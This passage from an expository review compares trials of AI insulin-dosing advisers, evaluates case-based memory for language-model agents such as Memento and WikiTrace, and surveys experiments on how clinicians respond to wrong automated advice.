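The trial cannot count as evidence for fuzzy logic, because it is unclear how much of the Advisor is fuzzy. The trial's title calls the system "artificial intelligence-based", and Vettoretti and colleagues describe it similarly. MD-Logic and the Advisor share researchers, but MD-Logic controls a pump from moment to moment, whereas the Advisor reviews weeks of records and proposes new settings. Fuzzy rules that work well in MD-Logic would not necessarily suit the Advisor. According to Vettoretti and colleagues,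 a clinician has to approve the recommendations of the commercial version, Advisor Pro, before patients receive them.

### Weekly doses from a Bayesian model

Bayesian methods start from a prior estimate and move it as evidence arrives, by more when the evidence is strong. This addresses ignorance directly, since a week of ambiguous readings should hardly change a dose. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, tested an adviser of this kind from McGill University in Montreal. Once a week it goes through these steps:

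1. Collect the past week's glucose readings, insulin doses and meals.
2. Fit a mathematical model of how the person's glucose responds to food and insulin, starting from the current settings.
3. Estimate the basal dose and mealtime settings that would have worked best that week.
4. Mix these with the current settings, giving the new ones more weight if the model explains the week well and the estimates are precise.
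5. Make the recommendation less aggressive if glucose after meals has been running low.

A simplified example with one setting shows the principle. Suppose the current carbohydrate ratio is 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the week's data alone point to 8, with a standard deviation of 2. Bayesian updating weights each figure by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation:

new ratio = (1 × 10 + 0.25 × 8) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 9.6

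If the week's data were more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, their weight would be 4 and the new ratio would be 8.4.

The fourth step also gives some protection in novel conditions, because the doses change little after a week that does not fit the model. But a week of flu may fit the model quite well as a drop in insulin sensitivity. The adviser would then recommend more insulin for the following week, when the person may have recovered.

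In the trial, 84 adults with an HbA1c of at least 7.5 percent used the same dose-calculating app and the same type of sensor for 12 weeks. Half of them also received the algorithm's weekly changes. Average HbA1c fell from 8.6 to 8.1 percent in the algorithm group and from 8.6 to 8.5 percent in the control group. The algorithm lowered HbA1c by an estimated 0.40 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.75). Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. HbA1c worsened by half a point or more in 2 percent of the algorithm group and 21 percent of the control group, although the researchers chose this comparison after the trial.

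The sensor data did not show this improvement, and time in, above and below range did not differ between the groups. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the sensors were an older, less accurate type and that the trial was too small to detect such differences. Both explanations are plausible, but an effect that appears in one measure of glucose and not in another is less certain than one would judge from its p-value of 0.025 alone. Like the advisers in the ABC4D and PEPPER trials, the Bayesian adviser did not beat its comparison on time in range, which was the main measure in those trials.

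If the benefit is real, factors other than Bayesian statistics could explain it. The participants began with higher glucose than those in the ABC4D trial, so they had more room to improve. The algorithm changed basal as well as mealtime doses. People also overrode only 41 of its 504 weekly recommendations, about 8 percent, though accepting a week's settings differs from accepting each dose before a meal.

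### Crediting a method or a product

A randomized trial can only credit what differed between its groups:

| Adviser | Comparison | Main result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D | Same app without adaptation | Time in range +0.1 against +1.9 points | Case-based changes to mealtime doses |
| PEPPER | Ordinary calculator | Time in range 62.5 against 58.4 percent | Case-based doses, forecasts, alarms, dose limits and advice on carbohydrate |
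| DreaMed Advisor | Specialist physicians | No worse | Who chose the new pump settings |
| McGill adviser | Same app without the algorithm | HbA1c lower by 0.40 points | Weekly changes to basal and mealtime doses |

The PEPPER trial tested a whole product, so even if time in range had clearly improved, the trial could not have shown whether the cases or the alarms were responsible. The ABC4D and McGill trials come closer to testing a method because each switched one algorithm on or off within the same app. But they compared adapting the doses with leaving them largely unchanged, not with adapting them in another way. No trial in the table repeats Herrero and colleagues' comparison, with and without separate cases, in real patients.

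When a trial compares two algorithms, its result may not hold for others of the same type. Dermawan and Purbayanto recount that Pinsker and colleagues found one type of pump controller better than another, and that Steil objected that the result could not be extended to every controller of the losing type. The ABC4D trial is likewise evidence only against this particular case-based adviser, and a version that also adjusted basal doses might do better.

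Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven randomized trials of AI-based insulin systems, including ABC4D and PEPPER. They rated only one trial at low risk of bias, and did not pool the results because the systems and patients differed too much. They concluded that the systems appear safe over short periods and control glucose about as well as usual care. The review did not include the Nimri trial or the McGill trial, which was published ten months before the review's search ended. It therefore leaves out a positive result for an adviser that patients use themselves.

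According to the review, user acceptance is also an important reason some advisers work better than others, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a Chinese trial, doctors accepted 98.9 percent of a learned system's insulin recommendations for hospital patients, and the system matched senior physicians without clearly beating them.

How often the doses change may matter more. In another of the seven trials, by Nayak and colleagues, 39 adults with type 2 diabetes either used a voice assistant to adjust their basal insulin or received standard care. The assistant applied ordinary guideline rules that clinicians had approved. It averaged 7.3 adjustments in eight weeks, compared with 1.6 under standard care. Of its users, 81 percent reached their glucose goal, compared with 25 percent of the others. The McGill trial had a similar imbalance, with 504 weekly recommendations in one group and 65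 dose changes in the other. Fixed rules applied every week might have achieved much of what the Bayesian algorithm did.

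## Language-model agents that reuse stored cases

The case-based insulin advisers adapted only one number for each kind of meal. Adapting a more complex solution used to require hand-built knowledge, such as the facts about preparing chicken in the meal-planning program CHEF. A large language model can read an account of an old problem and rewrite its solution for a new one, so researchers have revived case-based reasoning as a memory for language-model agents.

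In a language-model agent, the model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code, reads the results and continues until it finishes the task. Its parameters usually stay fixed after training, so without a memory it would start every task with no record of earlier attempts. A case memory stores each attempt with its outcome. For a new task, the program finds similar attempts and adds them to the text the model reads, so the model can use them without retraining. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes case memory from memories that keep only general strategies or skills. *Springdrift* (2026) explains that outcomes matter because ordinary document search treats a document that led to ten failures the same as one that led to ten successes.

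### How Memento chooses its cases

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2025) describes a research assistant made of two language models. The planner, GPT-4.1, breaks a question into subtasks. The executor, usually o4-mini, carries them out with web search, a code interpreter and other tools. The program then saves the question, the plan and a reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) as a case. When a new question arrives, the program gives the planner a few stored cases, typically four, which may include failures.

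The simpler way to choose them is to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and take the nearest ones. Memento can also learn which cases are useful. A small neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *c*), the probability that the planner will succeed on question *s* if it sees case *c*. After each attempt, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log *Q*(*s*, *c*) if the answer was right, or −log(1 − *Q*(*s*, *c*)) if it was wrong

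If the network gave a case an estimate of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 after a right answer and 1.61 after a wrong one, so a wrong answer changes the network more. The program picks the cases with the highest estimates, so it can learn to pass over a case that looks similar but doesn't help. But a right answer is weak evidence that a case was useful, because the planner might have succeeded without it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, learned retrieval beat plain similarity by only 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points.

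Neither method has a similarity threshold, so the planner gets the four best cases even when none of them is close. A spam filter that always retrieves three emails has the same weakness.

### New questions of a familiar kind

The researchers tested Memento on unfamiliar material by filling its case bank from four question sets and testing it on three others, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA. They reported that case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points compared with the same system, using the same models and tools, with case memory switched off.

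This shift was modest because all seven sets contain factual questions with short answers. MuSiQue's questions require combining several facts, but so do those in 2Wiki, which supplied some of the cases. The held-out questions were new to the case bank, but the models may have been trained on them. The executor scored 84.0 percent on Bamboogle without tools, a planner or cases, and Zhou and colleagues found signs that the models' training data included material from these benchmarks.

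It is also unclear how much the match between old and new questions mattered. Across the seven sets, retrieving one case raised the average score from 72.2 to 77.9 percent. Retrieving four raised it only to 78.5 percent, and retrieving 32 raised it to 78.1 percent. The cases may have mainly shown the planner what a good plan looks like, so almost any successful example might have worked. Giving the planner randomly chosen cases would test this.

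Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, point out that researchers have no agreed standard for claiming that an agent generalizes. One team may make the claim because its agent handles objects in several indoor settings, and another because its agent works on travel and shopping websites. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose placing every test in a hierarchy of domains and tasks. Memento's held-out sets would be very close in that hierarchy to the sets that supplied its cases.

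### Separating the cases from the search tools

Zhou and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. Each score below is the percentage of answers that another language model judged to match the correct answer.

| Version | Seven question sets | SimpleQA (short facts) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 62.8 | 21.5 | 8.7 |
| With search and other tools | 60.7 | 84.8 | 15.8 |
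| With tools and a planner | 72.2 | 89.7 | 17.4 |
| With tools, a planner and cases | 80.4 | 95.0 | 24.4 |

On SimpleQA, tools added 63 points and cases added 5. On the expert questions, tools and cases each added about 7 points. On the seven question sets, tools alone slightly lowered the score, and the planner contributed more than the cases did. The paper compares Memento's 80.4 percent with 60.5 percent for a search agent trained specially for such questions, but that agent used a much smaller model. Memento without cases still beat it by almost 12 points.

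A second experiment suggests a smaller benefit. The researchers ran the system over the questions five times, letting it collect cases as it went. Accuracy with learned retrieval rose from 80.5 to 85.4 percent. It also rose without cases, from 78.7 to 84.5 percent, so the case bank cannot explain most of the improvement. The system with cases led by 1.8 points in the first round and about 1 point in the last, compared with 8.2 points in the table.

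### Games, data science and new apps

Memento's design did not transfer easily to another kind of task. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) adapted it to play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, using a small model, GPT-5 nano. The best possible result was a draw, which the direct adaptation never achieved. Most games ended because the agent made an invalid move or the program could not read its answer.

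A re-engineered version drew 82 percent of its games, but it still rated every move in a lost game as equally bad, even the good ones. It also had no cases to retrieve for positions it had never met. Rada and Lisý therefore had the model review each move after the game and periodically turn the reviews into general rules. Draws rose to 83 percent with the reviews alone and to 87 percent with the rules added, so most of the gain came from rules that apply beyond the stored cases.

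Evidence from data science is more limited. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, gave an agent a memory of its earlier solutions, including their code and scores. The agent used Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run locally, and entered two public prediction competitions four times each. In one, accuracy was 81.5 percent with cases and 81.0 percent without. In the other, the agent without cases improved more. All the retrieved cases came from the competition the agent was working on, so the trial did not test whether experience transfers to a new problem.

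*Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead used past cases to train models to call other programs correctly. The method estimated from each case how much reasoning the task needed and recorded which mistakes occurred, such as a missing argument. This information shaped the rewards during training. The best model made 88.4 percent of its calls correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 more than after standard reinforcement learning, and its reasoning was 26 percent shorter. However, the method changes the model's parameters, and the main attraction of a case memory is that it avoids doing so.

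*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of novelty. It compares several memory systems on everyday tasks in phone-style apps, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three older systems, AWM, ReasoningBank and ExpeL, store workflows, strategies or rules drawn from past attempts. The paper's own system, WikiTrace, stores short lessons and links each one to the full record of the attempt behind it.

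| Memory | Score on familiar apps | Score on new apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 72.7 |
| AWM | 79.3 | 73.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 80.8 | 70.7 |
| ExpeL | 80.5 | 70.0 |
| WikiTrace | 89.5 | 75.8 |

WikiTrace gained 14 points on familiar apps but only 3 on new ones, which is little more than the variation between runs. Two of the older memory systems scored lower than an agent with no memory. But in a crafting game, WikiTrace raised the score on unseen tasks from 56 to 81, so stored experience can help with new tasks when the rules stay the same.

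### Searching for what the records lack

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that some off-distribution inputs require agents, because no adjustment to a model's parameters can supply a fact missing from both its training data and the new inputs. An agent can look the fact up, use a calculator or refer the problem to a person. In the clinic where every patient's marker is 20, for example, it might find a recent study of such patients. Bringing in outside information in this way avoids the impossibility results described earlier.

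The paper presents an argument but no experiment. Wang and colleagues' main proposition, which they call "tautological by design", is that adding outside resources can only enlarge the set of problems a system could solve. This does not show that an agent will choose the right resource, and they concede that it may retrieve the wrong document or compound its errors over several steps.

The argument also supports search tools better than case memories. A case bank holds only earlier attempts, so it cannot supply a fact missing from all of them. The paper's strict definition of an agent requires a system to diagnose how an input is unfamiliar before choosing a response. Memento would not meet this definition, because it retrieves cases for every question, familiar or not.

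### Cases that mislead

Stored experience can make an agent fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures by agents using a memory, all on tasks the agent had solved in three out of three attempts without one. Another language model judged that following a stored item had led the agent to fail in 52 percent of them. Most often the item was wrong. In other failures the item was sound but did not apply, or the agent misused it or overlooked a better one. The remaining failures had no visible link to the memory, and some probably happened by chance, since agents do not act the same way every time.

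In a household simulation, an agent had to examine an object under a lamp. The agent had a wrong rule, drawn from an earlier attempt, that the task was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The record of that attempt contradicted the rule, but the agent couldn't see it. WikiTrace lets the agent open that record before acting. Wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 13 failures with this access and 26 without it, which supports keeping the original cases as well as the lessons drawn from them.

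An accurate case can also do harm if it is retrieved for the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in a simulated science laboratory. Its memory supplied a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, although an agent without a memory solved the task. A medical equivalent would be retrieving a record of raising one patient's insulin for another patient who needs less, because the two descriptions share most of their words. In the simulation, linking opposite cases so that the agent also gets a warning largely fixed the problem.

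*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested lessons that agents had written after single tasks. Many lessons helped on close variants of those tasks but did harm on tasks that were only superficially similar, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule stated too broadly, and narrowing the rule could keep its benefit.

Cases also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents learned to use a tool, the tool changed, and they then faced a task that depended on what they had done before. In every form of memory tested, out-of-date experience lost much of the benefit of valid experience, and the more often agents had used a tool, the more they relied on what they remembered. This is concept drift. The spam filter ECUE maintains its case base, but Memento has no equivalent process and, as Stocker notes, keeps every case.

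Without such maintenance, errors can multiply. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an agent may imitate a faulty record and then store the result as a new case, which misleads it again later. Having the model revise its own memory does not always solve the problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked through 200 tasks and condensed its successes and failures into five strategies. Two of the five were versions of the same rule, which the model had made up.

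Most of these agents act on their own, but the same faults can affect advice to people. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that a vivid personal story in memory could outweigh general guidance. If an agent had stored a remark that coffee relieved someone's migraine, it might recommend coffee and give too little weight to medical caution.

### Stronger models

Memento's planner and executor date from early 2025, and a more capable model may have less to learn from old cases. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its tic-tac-toe games against the perfect opponent without any memory, so memory could not have helped it much in Rada and Lisý's test.

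Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on 99 software bugs, with a store of 300 earlier repairs. Before starting on a bug, the model read a short structured summary of one earlier repair, either the one the program ranked most relevant or the one the benchmark's designers had marked as related.

| Model | Bugs fixed with no memory | With the retrieved summary | With the summary marked as related |
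|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 percent | 24.2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 percent | 27.3 percent | 26.3 percent |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3 percent | 32.3 percent | 32.3 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5 percent | 39.4 percent | 42.4 percent |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5 percent | 50.5 percent | 50.5 percent |

The three weaker models did slightly better and the two stronger ones did worse. Better retrieval would not have prevented the decline, since the stronger models also did worse when given the related repair. Chen and colleagues suggest that an old case can guide a middling model but distracts one that would have found the fault by itself.

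The figures come from one run per model. When the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 three times without a memory, it fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Opus 4.8's drop of eight in bugs fixed is less likely to be chance, but the run needs repeating.

*EpiCon* (2026), by contrast, gave GPT-5.6-Luna a memory built for weaker models, and the model's scores rose on all four benchmarks, including from 51.2 to 57.2 on maths problems with pictures. Opus 4.8 had as much room to improve on the software bugs as GPT-5.6-Luna had on the maths problems, so a lack of room cannot explain why Opus 4.8 did worse with a memory and GPT-5.6-Luna did better. The kind of task and the form of the memory also differed, and no experiment here varies them one at a time.

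Chen and colleagues recommend briefly testing each model without a case memory before adding one. The same applies when a developer upgrades the model behind an existing case-based adviser, because cases that helped the old model may worsen the new one's performance.

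## How people decide when the system's advice is wrong

Wrong advice from a decision support system does harm only if somebody acts on it. Supporters of case-based and rule-based systems often argue that people can inspect the cases or rules behind the advice and catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and seeing what they do with it.

People tend to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them, which is known as automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice (errors of commission) from failing to act because the system gave no prompt (errors of omission). People can also reject good advice. Users of the insulin adviser ABC4D may have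 done so when they reduced the doses it recommended, and nurses may do so after many false sepsis alerts.

Three abilities can help a person correct bad advice. When MYCIN, a program for meningitis and blood infections, recommended only tetracycline for cholera, a doctor might have noticed that the case was unusual for the program, noticed that the advice was wrong because it left out fluids, or known the right treatment. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a doctor may recognize an unusual case without knowing whether the advice is wrong, or distrust the advice without knowing a better treatment.

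### Biased advice about respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The clinicians assessed the first two patients without advice, with 73.0 percent accuracy. For the next six, they also saw a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, were also shown explanatory heatmaps that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

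| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians given biased advice did 2.3 points better when they saw heatmaps, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, though not enough to undo the harm.

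Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's version of the article shows an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia, with the collarbones and spine highlighted. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmap showed the shortcut without identifying it as one, so to catch the error, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs and conclude that the prediction was worthless.

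The clinicians' accuracy without advice suggests that the biased model led many of them away from a correct diagnosis they could have reached alone. The harm from a biased prediction was also much larger than the benefit from a sound one. On these figures, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good if its predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent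 correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong.

### Unfamiliar examples

People might be most useful when a case is unlike the model's training data, since they can draw on knowledge that the data lack. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this on three tasks. Two were to predict whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial and whether they would reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks learned from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the unfamiliar examples were younger defendants. The third task was to identify which of five professions a short biography described. That model learned from longer biographies, and the unfamiliar ones were shorter.

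For each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar examples. Some saw the model's predictions and explanations while deciding, and others had no help. The table compares the unaided workers with the model alone.

| Accuracy, percent | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
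| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

In every task, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar examples. On unfamiliar examples the gap was usually smaller, but people never significantly beat the model. In the task about defendants, the gap narrowed because the model got much worse. People's accuracy also fell, to little more than the 50 percent that guessing would give.

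When the model was wrong about release terms, participants' decisions matched its predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. The same was true of participants who had never seen the predictions, so this difference is not evidence that people detected bad advice. Participants judged young defendants differently from the way the model did. Showing people the predictions made them agree with more of the wrong ones.

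A 22-year-old defendant does not look unusual to a person, so participants could recognize that the case was unfamiliar to the model only if they knew which ages were missing from its training data. A developer could print those ages beside the advice, but this experiment did not test such a warning.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants edit a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. Participants found this more useful than a fixed explanation in both defendant tasks, but it did not make them more accurate or less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

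### Similar cases, rules and feature weights

The best evidence for showing people similar cases comes from a small experiment. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession a biography described. Each person first made 16 decisions alone, then made them again with a model's predictions, six of which were wrong. For half of the second round, the program showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed the two most similar examples from the training data, with both the model's prediction and the true answer for each. Pooling the paper's counts for the two tasks gives these results:

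| Correct decisions, percent | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 70 | 88 | 88 |
| When the model was wrong | 44 | 21 | 44 |

Feature weights and similar cases helped people equally when the model was right. When it was wrong, feature weights halved people's accuracy, while similar cases left it unchanged. Part of that difference is luck, because participants working alone had already done better on the wrongly predicted cases they later saw with similar cases (49 percent correct) than on those they later saw with feature weights (40 percent).

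The similar cases helped mainly by showing participants whether the model had been right about them. When it had been wrong about both, participants made the right decision despite its wrong advice 20 times out of 23. Otherwise they did so only 14 times out of 55. In the income task, two similar cases that the model had got wrong also showed participants the right answer. For example, if the model had wrongly predicted that both people earned less than $50,000, participants could see that both had earned more.

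This signal shows where the model is known to fail, but it doesn't show that a case is new. If a patient resembles nobody on record, the model may still have been right about the nearest cases, and the display would then make the model's advice look well supported. Most of the participants were also experienced with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found that explaining advice with rules or past cases made people follow it more often, even when it was wrong, and that neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions. They asked 45 people, most with no experience of diabetes, to choose insulin doses with a fictitious adviser that was right two thirds of the time. One group saw the advice with rules, for example that the adviser would have suggested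 a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. A second group saw the advice with past situations, and a third saw only the advice.

The choice of cases may explain why the two experiments disagree. Van der Waa and colleagues showed people one past situation in which the same advice had proved correct and another in which different advice had, so neither example showed the system making a mistake. Chen and colleagues showed the nearest examples whether or not the model had been right about them. If a case-based system shows only its successes, people have a reason to agree with its advice but no way to check it.

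Other comparisons also conflict. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) concludes that examples can make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. It cites two studies. Wang and Yin found that feature weights, but not examples, helped people reject wrong predictions. Morrison and colleagues found that sound examples attached to wrong advice misled experts in particular.

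In a separate experiment, van der Waa and colleagues found that seeing rules helped people identify which factor had decided the system's advice, but did not help them predict what it would recommend in a new situation. People who saw rules felt they understood the system better, yet how well people thought they understood it did not correlate with how well they did.

These experiments test whether users catch errors when they see one decision at a time. A specialist can also review a whole set of rules before anyone uses it. The bias towards boys in the Ottawa triage rules is visible in the full list, but a nurse who saw one rule for one child would probably miss it. The case for readable rules is stronger for this kind of review, which none of these experiments tested.

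Explaining the purpose of advice may work better than explaining its inputs. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) found that players of two games avoided more poor suggestions when the system showed the intermediate goal of each suggestion. A player can judge whether a goal makes sense without knowing how the program works. Similarly, if MYCIN had displayed its goal of killing the bacteria, a doctor might have asked how to keep the patient alive in the meantime.

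### Language models that give reasons and citations

A language model can produce a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians trained in the use of AI either error-free advice or advice containing errors, and let them choose whether to consult it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports diagnostic scores of 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice and about 14 points less in the group that received errors. It attributes the drop to using AI, but both groups had AI advice, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues found almost the same gap between sound and biased advice without heatmaps, and about four fifths of it was harm compared with having no advice.

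Citations might help, since they let a doctor check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

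| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77 percent) | 17 of 50 (34 percent) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35 percent) | 23 of 25 (92 percent) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 66 percent of the others. But it could mislead physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Committing to an answer first did not protect them, since they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of those 23 decisions.

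The citations may not have caused all of this, because nobody assigned supportive or unsupportive citations at random, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The errors were also CORA's own rather than planted, so there were only 48 decisions in which a physician started with the right answer and then received wrong advice.

Plain-language reasons have a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without reasons and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Prior knowledge seems to matter more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations from language models and other sources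 made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Adapting poor advice

People can also use wrong advice as a starting point. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that resembles case-based reasoning. A neural network finds past patients similar to the current one, and the system estimates the risk of death under each of 12 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions on 6,928 past patients. That advantage disappeared in two kinds of complex case, one of which was patients with abnormal signs in several organs.

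The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3 percent of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The firmer result is that bad advice did not make these specialists' choices worse.

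They did this by adjusting bad recommendations rather than rejecting them outright. Seeing a treatment recommended made physicians 19 percentage points more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they more often chose a plan one step away, for example with slightly more fluid, and those plans were often optimal. In effect, they did the adapting that is difficult for case-based programs. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", which had made them think longer about the patient.

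Adapting advice works only when the advice is nearly right. For a patient unlike any on record, the best treatment may differ from the recommended one by more than a small adjustment. Less direct advice did not help either. Physicians shown a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment only 42.9 percent of the time, and when the list wrongly included good treatments, they tended to avoid those too.

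Designers can make people think harder, for instance by slowing them down before they accept a suggestion. According to Chen and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that this improved people's use of advice but that people liked it less. Thinking harder also cannot supply knowledge that people lack, and regular use of a system may erode the knowledge they have. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after routinely working with AI. A hospital that counts on its staff to overrule bad advice may therefore need to have them handle some cases without the system.
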